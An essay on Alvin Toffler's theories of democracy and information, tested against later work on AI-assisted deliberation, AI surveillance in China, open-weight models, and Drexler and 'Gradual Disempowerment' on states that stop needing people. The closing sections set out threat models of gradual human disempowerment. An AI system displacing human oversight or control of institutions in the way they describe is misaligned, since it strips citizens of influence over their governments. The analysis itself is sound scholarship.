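In December 1977 the cable company Warner launched Qube, an interactive television service in Columbus, Ohio. Toffler later gave the keynote speech at what he called the world's first "electronic town hall", where residents of a suburb used Qube to join a planning commission meeting from their living rooms. They pressed buttons to vote on zoning, housing codes and a proposed highway, spoke on air, and could tell the chair to move on to the next item. The system worked, but it was a poor test of semi-direct democracy because only subscribers could take part and their votes did not bind the commission. Warner ended the interactive service in 1984 because it cost too much.

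Washington State ran a much larger experiment in the 1970s, called Alternatives for Washington. More than 60,000 people took part through focus groups, surveys and local meetings, according to Clement Bezold's *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures* (2010). Newspapers and broadcasters distributed the material. Participants developed eleven possible futures for the state and voted on them, and the governor then asked the public to work through the budget priorities that followed. At Toffler's request, Bezold had edited a book on such experiments, published in 1978.

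Five years after the programme ended, the state budget office told Bezold's group that about 80 percent of the recommendations were in place, even though legislators had taken little part and the next governor was hostile. Bezold believes the programme had built enough public understanding to survive the change of governor. That may be so, but nobody knows how many of the proposals would have passed anyway, since ideas that win a statewide vote are likely to be popular with politicians too. Bezold also says that leaders often ignore such programmes when their predecessors started them.

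Members of Congress set up the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future in 1976 to brief one another on long-term trends. *The Third Wave* quotes the Clearinghouse's description of a week in which members voted on issues including gas prices, Rhodesia, the Panama Canal, food stamps and endangered species. Al Gore and Newt Gingrich took part in the Clearinghouse. It helped legislators look ahead but gave citizens no part in decisions, so it put only half of anticipatory democracy into practice.

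Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the possible effects of new technologies. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw it. Over two decades it published about 750 studies, which usually set out options without recommending one.

According to The New Republic, Gingrich had admired the Tofflers for more than twenty years when he became Speaker of the House in January 1995. Their previous book had been remaindered within a year, but *Creating a New Civilization* (1995), a short collection made largely from their earlier work, became a best-seller with a foreword by Gingrich. *Gingrich's Gurus* (1995), a less enthusiastic article in The Mises Review, quotes him calling the book "an effort to empower citizens". That year the new Republican majority cut off money for member-run groups like the Clearinghouse and closed the Office of Technology Assessment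 to save about $20 million a year.

Toffler was not a strong supporter of the Office in 1980, though critics of its closure see irony in it. He listed the Office among the "appendages" through which Congress had built a bureaucracy of its own. Its closure still poses a problem for his theory. If a growing decision load forces institutions to adapt, an overloaded legislature should not have been able to dismiss its technology advisers and keep working without them. Congress did so for more than two decades, until its audit agency set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Zócalo Public Square's *The Muddled Legacy of Alvin Toffler* quotes Farhad Manjoo, who thought that Toffler's diagnosis had largely proved right but that futurism itself had "fallen out of favor".

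In a 1996 review of the Tofflers' *Creating a New Civilization* (1995) for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, law student Elizabeth Weiss questioned who would benefit from their reforms. She worried that an educated elite would control knowledge, the main resource of the new society, and pointed out that the people announcing the new era were those best placed to thrive in it. She also thought it rash to drop a working system of government so soon. The best reply to that objection is that Toffler had asked for thousands of local experiments before anyone changed a national constitution. Choosing citizens by lot partly answers her worry about an elite, since a lottery takes no account of education, but whoever briefs those citizens would still have great influence over them.

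In the 2000s the political scientist David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University developed "anticipatory governance", a close parallel to Toffler's idea. The term refers to a society's capacity to manage new technologies while it still can. The approach combines foresight with public engagement, and brings social scientists into laboratories so that researchers think about consequences as they work. In March 2008 Guston's centre helped run a forum on technologies for enhancing human abilities, in which 74 citizens at six sites across the United States met in person and online and wrote recommendations. The forum closely resembled Toffler's social future assemblies and had the same limitation, because officials did not have to respond to the recommendations.

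### When machines take the decisions

Toffler never wrote his theory as an equation. A simple reconstruction is

people needed = (decisions required − decisions machines can make) ÷ decisions per person

Suppose a country needs 100,000 political decisions a year and one person can properly make 500. Without machines, it needs 200 people to make them. If the load grows tenfold, it needs 2,000, which is the widening Toffler predicted. But if machines can make 950,000 of the million decisions, people have to make only 50,000, and that takes 100 people, half the original number.

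When the number of decisions grows tenfold, machines must make 90 percent of them to keep the number of people at 200. If machines make more than that, fewer people are needed. AI could have a similar effect without deciding anything. If it reads files and drafts answers well enough for one official to make 5,000 decisions a year instead of 500, 200 officials can handle the full million. The *Pueblo* assessor could have had software pick out the five riskiest missions and spent 36 minutes on each. But if the software had also rated the *Pueblo* "minimal", nobody would have read its page.

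AI may also add to the load by creating new products to regulate and by making complaints and lawsuits easier to write. If the load reached 10 million and machines could handle 9 million, the country would need 2,000 people again. So the theory no longer gives a definite answer, because the result depends on whether the load grows faster than the machines' share of it. The formula also treats all decisions alike, from a parking permit to a declaration of war. People could keep 5 percent of the decisions and still control everything important, though the 100 people who made them would be very powerful.

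Toffler wrote in *The Third Wave* that any political structure, "even with banks of IBM 370 computers", could handle only so much information. The 370, IBM's main line of large computers in the 1970s, could sort records but not judge a policy proposal. His statement remains true, because every machine has some limit. But his conclusion that democracy must widen requires that limit to be lower than the amount of information a government has to handle, and he simply assumed that it was.

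Economists have since published the opposite argument, starting from Friedrich Hayek rather than Toffler. Hayek wrote in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument if AI can do all human cognitive work. They model a company with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café, and ask who should own the assets.

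Central ownership helps headquarters coordinate the cafés, but it leaves managers with less to fall back on if negotiations fail, which weakens their incentives. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and let α be the share of the ordinary value that the manager could realise alone. The parts of the manager's incentive that differ have a weight of λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership is therefore certain to do better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could realise 20 percent of the value alone, central ownership is certain to do better when coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 percent.

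Local ownership becomes better if, as in Hayek's argument, only the manager knows the neighbourhood's tastes and cannot pass this knowledge on, because headquarters then gains nothing from owning the ovens without her. AI removes this obstacle when it turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. The economist Herbert Simon stressed another limit, that no human brain could take in everything relevant to even a medium-sized firm, and AI removes this too. Toffler ruled out this second change with his remark about IBM computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and less local autonomy, though they also discuss forces that favour decentralisation, and they warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that their framework "appropriately highlights" the possibility.

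Acemoglu had raised the question earlier, in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate (cited here from the Khaleej Times reprint). Hayek believed that some knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Acemoglu noted that, on this view, even an all-powerful language model could not handle such knowledge. But he doubted that markets would keep information dispersed when a few giant companies were leading the technology.

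Toffler's claim is stronger for governments than for cafés. A café chain's headquarters can judge its decisions by profits, but citizens disagree about what counts as success. Many also form an opinion only after hearing the arguments, so no machine can collect their opinions beforehand. A government that wants to know what people would accept after discussion may have to let them hold that discussion or trust a prediction of how it would have gone.

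Others still expect the pressure to push people out of government. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), if AI systems make better decisions than their users, users will face strong pressure to let them decide, and competition will force even reluctant firms to follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a state that no longer depends on its citizens can take back their rights more easily. Bertsou and colleagues, in a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compare AI with rule by experts. Both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make decisions harder for citizens to understand or challenge.

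An experiment suggests that citizens may accept this at first. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that telling people about efficiency gains from AI in routine government work raised their trust in government but lowered their sense of control, in every policy area tested. Andrew Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, thinks that voters are used to handing over decisions because they choose politicians every few years and leave daily choices to them.

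If machines can handle the volume of decisions, democracy needs a defence that does not depend on that volume. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) offers one. It accepts that modern societies are too complex to manage without algorithms, much as Toffler thought them too complex for a small elite to manage. But it argues that the final decision belongs to the people because they are sovereign, however much data machines can process. This is a moral claim about who has the right to decide, and unlike Toffler's claim, it gives no reason to expect that the people will actually get to decide.

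### AI-assisted deliberation

AI can also make participation easier, so more people could share in decisions even if the number of decisions did not require it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that people could hand over to AI some of the work of taking part in lawmaking, which might make government more broadly democratic. Several projects have tried to use machines to help large groups discuss and agree.

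One of the most careful studies tested the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in Science in October 2024, after experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In a typical session, about five people wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined the predictions to select the best drafts. Participants then ranked these, criticised the winner and chose among revised versions.

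Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, a fairly small margin, and the mediators were not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, and the most successful statements addressed the dissenters' criticisms while keeping the majority's position. A demographically representative group of 200 people also used the system in a virtual citizens' assembly. The machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that was wrong. But the machine could serve many groups at once, which a human mediator cannot.

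Polis, an older system, uses simpler statistics and can handle thousands of people at a time. Participants write short statements and mark other people's with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cannot reply to one another, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If one group has 900 people and another has 100, a statement with 95 percent support in the large group and 10 percent in the small one has 86.5 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. A statement with 70 percent support in the large group and 65 percent in the small one has 69.5 percent support overall, but it scores about 0.46. This measure is a practical form of Toffler's minority power, although the designers reached it independently.

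Taiwan made Polis famous. In 2015 vTaiwan, a group of volunteers and officials, used it in a public consultation on Uber. Taxi drivers, passengers and Uber's supporters agreed on matters such as insurance and proper registration, and the government used the results in new rules. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its organisers said that about four in five had led to government action. As with Washington State's 80 percent, nobody knows how much of that action would have happened anyway. The government had no duty to follow the results, and vTaiwan lost momentum once ministries stopped bringing it important questions. Audrey Tang, who took part in vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, is nevertheless wary of AI. *A Widening Gulf*, from Plurality, the book Tang wrote with the economist Glen Weyl and others, says that AI has so far "empowered centralized top-down control".

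In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, held something close to a social future assembly. The county's population is expected to grow enormously by 2050, and local leaders asked residents what they wanted the place to be like in 25 years. Over about a month, 7,890 people used Polis to submit some 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Google's technology unit Jigsaw used AI to sort and summarise the results. Some 2,370 ideas had the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. Participants were self-selected, so their views may have differed from those of other residents. They also didn't have to say what should be cut to pay for their ideas, which makes broad agreement easier to find. Toffler's assemblies would have had staff to ask about such trade-offs.

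In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno's party, Team Mirai, uses AI to collect and sort the public's proposals for its manifesto. Anno won a seat in the upper house in July 2025, and the party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. Its legislators can introduce amendments and vote on laws, while the organisers in Kentucky and Taiwan could only hand over a report. But like other representatives, they can ignore the public's proposals.

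Participation on this scale adds to officials' workload. An official who spent fifteen seconds on each of Bowling Green's 4,000 ideas would need almost seventeen hours to read them, and most officials will read only the summary. Whoever runs the summarising software therefore has some of the influence that Toffler feared congressional staff would get. Polis partly guards against this, because organisers can publish the anonymous votes and anyone can repeat the calculation. A language model's summary is harder to check, because someone has to go back and read the ideas it left out.

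## Toffler's claim that information technology disperses power

In *Powershift* (1990), the last book of the trilogy that began with *Future Shock*, Toffler turned from how many decisions overloaded governments have to make to who makes them. He argued that power was coming to depend on knowledge, and that computers and networks were spreading knowledge beyond the experts and officials who used to control it, so power would spread too.

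### Violence, wealth and knowledge

Toffler defined power as the ability to make people act in a particular way, and he traced it mainly to violence, wealth and knowledge. He ranked these by versatility in a list of assumptions at the end of his book, which a blogger transcribed in Wirearchy's *Alvin Toffler's "PowerShift" … 25 Core Assumptions*. Violence is the least versatile because it mostly punishes. Wealth can reward as well as punish, and it can buy many other things. Knowledge is the most versatile because it can persuade people that doing what somebody wants is in their own interest, and it can head off trouble that would otherwise take force or money to settle. Castagna, in *Executive Book Report*, a summary for fellow US Marine officers, adds that the victims of violence often seek revenge and that wealth runs out.

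Toffler considered knowledge the most democratic source of power because it does not run out, any number of people can use it at once, and the poor can learn what the rich know. But he defined knowledge very widely. The Tofflers' later writing includes data, images, symbols, ideology and values, so propaganda counts as knowledge too. A shift of power towards knowledge in this sense does not by itself favour the weak.

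Toffler described a bureaucracy as storing information in "cubbyholes", such as a sales or an engineering department, and moving it through "channels", the managers who collect reports from below and combine them for their superiors. In his account, specialists have power because they control the cubbyholes, and middle managers because they control the channels. This system works as long as someone can predict who will need which information. When conditions change fast, problems arise that no department is responsible for. Detroit's carmakers dismissed the first small Opels and Citroëns in the late 1950s, Toffler wrote, because none of their units had the job of fighting foreign competition. As such problems arise, staff start passing information across departments, and managers lose the control that gave them power.

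In *Creating a New Civilization*, the Tofflers applied similar reasoning to one-party states. They argued that a party that restricts what people may say cuts itself off from news of its own mistakes, and that officials who fear punishment for bad news lie to their superiors. This describes the late Soviet Union well, but it has been a poor reason to expect other one-party states to lose ground. China's Communist Party still ruled alone at the end of 2024, when about 1.1 billion people in the country were online. The V-Dem Institute counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first autocratic majority in more than twenty years.

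Toffler opened the book with a long list of institutions in decline. Some of his examples have held up. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party lost office in 1993 after governing since 1955, though it returned in a coalition the next year, and neither IBM nor the three big American television networks regained the dominance they had around 1970. But an institution can lose power without the power dispersing. According to Toffler, American doctors had lost control of the health system to insurance companies, managed-care groups and the government, all far bigger than a doctor's practice. IBM's leading position in computing went to Microsoft, and later to a handful of companies that are larger than IBM ever was.

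### The fight over data

Toffler did not expect knowledge to spread smoothly or fairly. He thought it was distributed even more unequally than weapons or money, so redistributing it mattered more. In a passage from *Powershift* reprinted by The Marginalian, he wrote that the battle to control knowledge and the means of communication was "heating up all over the world". The book has chapters called "Net power", "The executive thought police" and "Total information war". Publishers Weekly's review highlighted the fight among retailers, manufacturers, banks and credit-card companies over customer data.

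Toffler's most instructive example is the supermarket. Manufacturers used to know more than shops did about what sold, which gave them an advantage in bargaining. Barcode scanners then gave retailers exact sales figures for every product, and the advantage shifted to them. Loyalty cards added information about individual shoppers, who in effect exchanged their data for discounts. The technology here creates new knowledge, and power goes to whoever owns the machine that records it.

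*Powershift* describes one mechanism that disperses power and another that concentrates it. Knowledge that people can copy tends to spread, while data that only one company can collect tends to accumulate with that company. Readers who remember Toffler only for predicting decentralisation overlook the second mechanism.

### A Magna Carta for cyberspace

The darker half of Toffler's claim is hard to find in the manifesto he signed four years later, *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994), which offered "a Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". His co-authors were Esther Dyson, who published a computer-industry newsletter; George Gilder, a conservative writer on economics; and George Keyworth, who had been President Reagan's science adviser. The Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank close to Newt Gingrich, published it. Toffler was not a typical conservative.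 The New Republic placed the Tofflers about equally far from Republicans who missed the 1950s and Democrats who missed the urban factory, and noted that both had worked for Henry Wallace's Progressive Party as students. The manifesto came with a notice that nobody had given it final approval, so it would be unfair to hold Toffler to every sentence.

The internet then connected 2.2 million computers. Dyson and colleagues argued that information technology was driving the cost of variety towards zero, so that mass production, mass media and mass institutions would all break up. Society would become too complex for any central bureaucracy to manage. They expected a government "vastly smaller", perhaps by half or more, and called this inevitable. Yet they also thought the transition would take more government activity than anything since the New Deal, and they made five proposals:

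1. Let cable and telephone companies build an interactive network together, joining the telephone companies' fibre to the cable lines that already ran into 57 million homes.
2. Replace price controls and barriers to entry in telecommunications with antitrust law.
3. Define property rights in the radio spectrum, in intellectual property and in cyberspace itself, including the right to privacy, with private ownership as the guiding principle.
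4. Rewrite tax and accounting rules so that companies can write off chips and computers as fast as they really go out of date, and can count knowledge as an asset.
5. Judge every policy by whether it standardises, centralises control, gathers people in one place or assumes a single mass culture.

Congress enacted much of the second proposal. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competitors and phased out most price controls on cable. By the end of 2006, the seven regional telephone companies had merged into three. The forecast of smaller government was wrong. Federal spending rose from about 20 percent of American national income in 1994 to about 23 percent in 2024.

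The manifesto's weakest claim is that inexpensive knowledge destroys economies of scale. Dyson and colleagues themselves quote a Forbes article's observation that people can copy information at almost no cost. This gives large producers an advantage. If a service costs $1 billion to build and almost nothing to copy, it costs $1,000 per user with a million users and $1 per user with a billion. No small competitor can match that price, and large producers have a further advantage where users want to be on the same network as their friends.

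They were more perceptive about gatekeepers. They argued that as long as lines into the home were scarce, whoever owned a line would decide what travelled along it, and that it hardly mattered whether the owner was public or private. They expected abundant capacity to solve the problem. Capacity did become abundant, but people's attention remained scarce, and the companies that rank search results and news feeds became the new gatekeepers.

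### Early objections

The best early criticism of such hopes, *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (Winner, 1984), came out six years before *Powershift* and did not mention Toffler. Winner criticized computer scientists such as Edward Feigenbaum and J. C. R. Licklider, who expected home computers to revive democracy. He rejected four assumptions he found in their writing: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information makes power more equal.

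Winner argued that people who cannot read well gain little from a data bank, just as they would gain little from another library. Knowledge helps a citrus farmer protect the crop from frost, but in politics it sometimes brings only "an enlightened impotence". He also argued that democracy rests on the idea that people have the right and the ability to rule, which data cannot establish. He expected the main winners to be multinational companies, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces, because they were already organised to exploit each new capability. Owning a personal computer, he wrote, no more made someone a match for the National Security Agency than a hang glider made its pilot a match for the US Air Force. He cited studies by James Danziger and colleagues, published in 1982, in which powerful groups usually adapted computers to keep control.

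Much of this dispute depends on whether cheap computing adds to people's existing resources or multiplies them. Suppose a citizens' group has 1 unit of political resources, the agency it opposes has 99, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The group wins 1 percent of the time. If computers give each side another 1,000 units, the group has 1,001 out of 2,100, and its chance rises to 48 percent. If computers multiply each side's resources by 1,000, its chance is still 1 percent. Toffler's conclusion depends on something like the first case. But he also called knowledge "the ultimate amplifier" of money and muscle, which sounds more like the second case, where those who already have more gain more.

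Winner was too dismissive of the first case, which does occur. In early 2011, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used mobile phones and Facebook to find one another and to organise faster than the police could respond, and both countries' presidents fell. People who had previously been unable to coordinate at all gained far more from cheap communication than the state did, at least until the state learned to watch the same networks. (Winner had seen this coming too. He warned that people who know that computers record what they do may decide that passivity is safest.)

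Rob Kling, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, criticized Toffler's *The Third Wave* in *Alvin Toffler and Technological Utopianism* (1991). He used "technological utopianism" for any analysis that makes a particular technology the key to a good society. He did not object to ideals, and pointed out that the United States began with some. Like Naughton, he complained that Toffler chose only examples that suited him. He added that the breathless style discouraged questions, and that the chapter on computers had only one paragraph on their possible problems. To counter Toffler's account, Kling cited the Americans who watched more than five hours of television a day and the large number who could not follow the manual for a household appliance.

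Much of Toffler's likely answer to the charge of utopianism is in *Powershift*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Takes Stock of the Present* (1990), the book makes no utopian promises, and Toffler offered it as "a general and incomplete map". He thought that too little concentration of power was as dangerous as too much, citing Lebanon, where armed groups fought one another without any effective government. He also warned that democracy would not cure the world's troubles. The charge therefore fits *Powershift* poorly, though it fits the 1994 manifesto much better. Kling's point about one-sided evidence still holds, because a gloomy writer can also choose examples to suit the thesis.

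### Harari's reversal

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could remove the limit on central control that Toffler had taken for granted. Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. Concentrating them was inefficient with twentieth-century technology, and Harari considers this one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. Machine learning can process enormous amounts of data centrally, and it works better with more data. A government that puts everything about a billion people into one database will therefore get better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial records on a million. Concentrating information and decisions, once a handicap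 for dictatorships, could become their decisive advantage.

The value of the larger database depends on the question. A government that wants to know its approval rating gains almost nothing from the extra people, because a random sample of a million already has a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point. But if a disease affects one person in a million, the smaller database holds about one case and the larger one about a thousand. Harari's main example, medical genetics, also involves looking for rare cases, as does searching for the few people who are organising a protest.

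Farrell, Newman and Wallace took the opposite view in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 article for Foreign Affairs. The three political scientists argued that AI could make it even harder for dictators to learn what their citizens think. Citizens who fear punishment hide their opinions, and censors remove much of what is expressed. An algorithm trained on what remains will produce results that roughly match what rulers already believe. When rulers act on those results, their actions shape the next round of data, and the error grows. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes their warning that AI can reinforce a regime's "own ideologies and fantasies". Algorithms in democracies are biased too, but the people they affect can see the bias and protest, with some chance of success. The Tofflers had made a similar argument about one-party states, in which frightened officials,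 rather than algorithms, misinformed the rulers.

More data does not correct this kind of error. If 30 percent of a population opposes a policy and half of those opponents pretend to support it, the records will show 15 percent opposition whether they cover a million people or a billion. Harari might propose measuring something people cannot fake. He imagines a North Korea where citizens wear bracelets that detect whether they are angry when they see a picture of the leader. But a raised pulse can also come from fear or from climbing stairs.

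Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested the argument with data on censorship in China. He found that the more past censorship and repression there was in an AI's training data, the less accurately it identified posts to censor. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people started to say what they really thought. Adding more data of the same kind helped little. Data from freer countries helped more, so a dictatorship can partly overcome the problem by training its AI on that data.

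AI also does not change why dictators choose bad advisers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for the ruler, who then prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones and so makes worse decisions. AI could in principle give such a ruler accurate information that subordinates might withhold to protect their careers, but those same subordinates would choose its data and test its answers.

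Both sides can be right, because staying in power and governing well are different tasks, and different mistakes matter for each. Harari describes a Palestinian labourer whom Israeli forces arrested in October 2017 because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "hurt them". They released him once they understood the error, which had harmed him considerably but had almost no effect on the authorities. A police force can tolerate many such false alarms, and may even benefit if they make people nervous. A planning ministry that misjudges the harvest can neither tolerate the error as easily nor benefit from it.

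### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful evidence concerns policing. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They compared 9,267 instances of political unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 (ScienceBlog, *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*). China has just over 330 prefectures, the administrative level below the province, so the average prefecture had about one recorded event every three months.

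Local purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras rose significantly in the quarter after an episode of unrest. "We see a strong relationship with unrest," Martin Beraja said in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*.

It was harder to show that the technology worked. A simple comparison of places with and without cameras would mislead, because the police buy cameras where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely but which no police force controls. In outline, they estimated

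unrest = *a* + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × facial recognition)

where a higher value for weather means better conditions for protest. The number *b* is the effect of such weather in a place without the technology, and *c* is the change in that effect as a place acquires more of it. They found that *c* was negative: weather that usually brings people onto the streets brought out fewer where the authorities had already invested heavily. The result held when they allowed for differences in local wealth.

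This evidence is good but indirect. The data on unrest come from news reports, so if a city that bought cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the figures would show a fall in unrest that had not happened. The design also leaves unclear whether any real fall came from the software identifying protesters or simply from people seeing the cameras.

Beraja and colleagues also found that the industry benefited. Companies produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract than in the two years before. The new products included commercial ones, and the companies became more likely to export. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent and the spending on it pays for further innovation. If that is right, Toffler was wrong to expect political control to hold back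 a knowledge economy, since in this case the demand for control helped one of its leading industries grow.

AI surveillance has since expanded from faces to language. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that Chinese companies were using AI to do much of the routine work of online censorship, and that the state was developing language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which would let it monitor conversations that few censors can read. Democracies buy similar equipment. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on British Home Office documents about live facial recognition as well as research about repression in Xinjiang. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues list surveillance and shifts in the balance of power among the threats to democracy's foundations, but they also think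 AI could give citizens new ways to take part. None of this research settles Harari's larger claim that AI will make dictatorships better at running an economy.

### Models that anyone can download

Harari did not think the outcome was fixed. Democracy Digest's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* quotes him as advising people who dislike the idea of a digital dictatorship to stop too much data from collecting "in too few hands" and to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralised processing. Open-weight AI models come closest to testing the second part of this advice in practice. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, change it and keep using it without the developer's permission.

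The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. At the end of 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. These comparisons include only models that the public can use, and the leading laboratories have better ones that they have not released.

Many people use open-weight models. A study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, found that open-weight models handled about a third of the text by late 2025. That figure overstates their general popularity, because most people use AI through a company's own app rather than OpenRouter. Large companies use them too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba,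 because it was good, fast and cheap. Free weights therefore help small organisations but also save big ones money.

Running the best models takes expensive hardware. DeepSeek's R1, which the Chinese company released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, which requires nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A university or a medium-sized company can afford that, and others can rent it by the hour, but a household would have to use a smaller, weaker model.

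Those who do have the hardware can alter the model as well as use it. R1 avoided questions that the Chinese government dislikes, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within a month of its release, the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer them and published the altered version. No customer of a closed model could have done this. A supplier also cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. It can decide not to publish the next set, however, and very few organisations have the computing power to train a replacement.

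Whether this amounts to power depends on the task. Suppose a local campaign group can run one copy of a model and a government ministry can run 10,000. One copy is enough to read a 900-page budget or draft a legal complaint, so for those tasks the group gains nearly as much as the ministry, as Toffler hoped. But if the task is to read everybody's messages or flood a public consultation with comments, the number of copies matters, and the ministry has 10,000 times as many. Open weights don't close that gap, and they are as useful to censors as to campaigners. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had been working on a tool to search Western social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government. The tool appeared to run on Llama, which Meta had published for anyone to download.

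## Drexler's warning that states may stop needing people

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described how governments could come to need fewer people, or none. Toffler, by contrast, thought that a growing decision load would make governments need more people in politics.

### A state that can discard people

Drexler contrasted states with dogs. Dogs evolved to please people because people chose which dogs would survive and breed. States spread by growth, imitation and conquest, and to survive they had to use people as leaders, police and soldiers. A state could gain from pleasing its people, but its survival did not depend on doing so.

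Drexler wrote that most people in most states are workers, future workers or people raising future workers, and that most workers make, move or grow things. He expected engineers to build assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Assemblers would take over the physical work, and advanced AI could replace engineers, scientists, administrators and even leaders. A state with both "could prosper while discarding anyone, or even (in principle) everyone".

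Drexler thought the effects would depend on whom the state served. A democracy would no longer need people as bureaucrats or taxpayers, and he thought some of the results might be welcome. He saw more danger in totalitarian states, which had killed millions of their own citizens even when they needed workers and mass murder was hard to organise. Advanced technology would remove both restraints. He also expected these states to use AI that understands speech to listen to everybody. That had previously taken enormous numbers of staff; East Germany's secret police had roughly one employee or informer for every sixty people.

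Drexler divided states into two kinds and treated each state's kind as settled in advance, which is the weak point in his argument. If a democracy became democratic partly because it needed its people, losing that need could turn it into the other kind of state.

His remedies help a democracy to develop the new technologies first and to think clearly, but they too give citizens no new leverage over a government that can manage without them. Above all, he wanted to keep oppressive states from getting there first. In chapter 12 he rejected a research ban because it would leave the work to whoever ignored it. He wanted democracies to stay ahead, to cooperate with rivals where they could, and to build "active shields", defensive machines that would work like an immune system against hostile replicators. He also proposed two ways to help the public judge technical questions. In "fact forums",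 opposing experts would argue before a referee until it was clear which facts they agreed on. A hypertext publishing system would let readers attach criticism to any published claim.

Nobody has built Drexler's assemblers. Later versions of the argument rely on AI and ordinary robots instead.

### Losing influence gradually

The fullest of these versions is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025. It parallels Drexler's warning but does not cite him. Its history of the state relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they depended on them for taxes, labour and military service.

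Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people those institutions relied on. It does not require any machine to plot against people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence that keep institutions working in people's interest. One kind is deliberate, such as voting, striking and boycotting. The other exists because institutions cannot run without people, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it fail.

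Most people have money to spend because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. If AI does the work, this income stops reaching households unless somebody redistributes it. Companies and students will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the replacement more likely.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a creed going without human followers. The paper's example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies produced the same persona with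 little prompting. This shows that machines can preserve a cultural pattern, but it is little evidence that they can spread one alone, since people did the posting.

States need people to pay taxes, enforce order and run the legal system. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, as Filipino marines did in 1986 when Ferdinand Marcos sent them against a crowd in Manila. Marcos fled the country within days. But automated forces would obey whoever controlled them. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may be unable to follow them without AI of their own.

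*Gradual Disempowerment* makes its best argument when it explains why these institutions might not correct one another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. People then have money, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If they ask it to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they hear about the government. If they demand more direct votes as a safeguard, policy becomes more exposed to manipulated opinion. Companies that profit from automation can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

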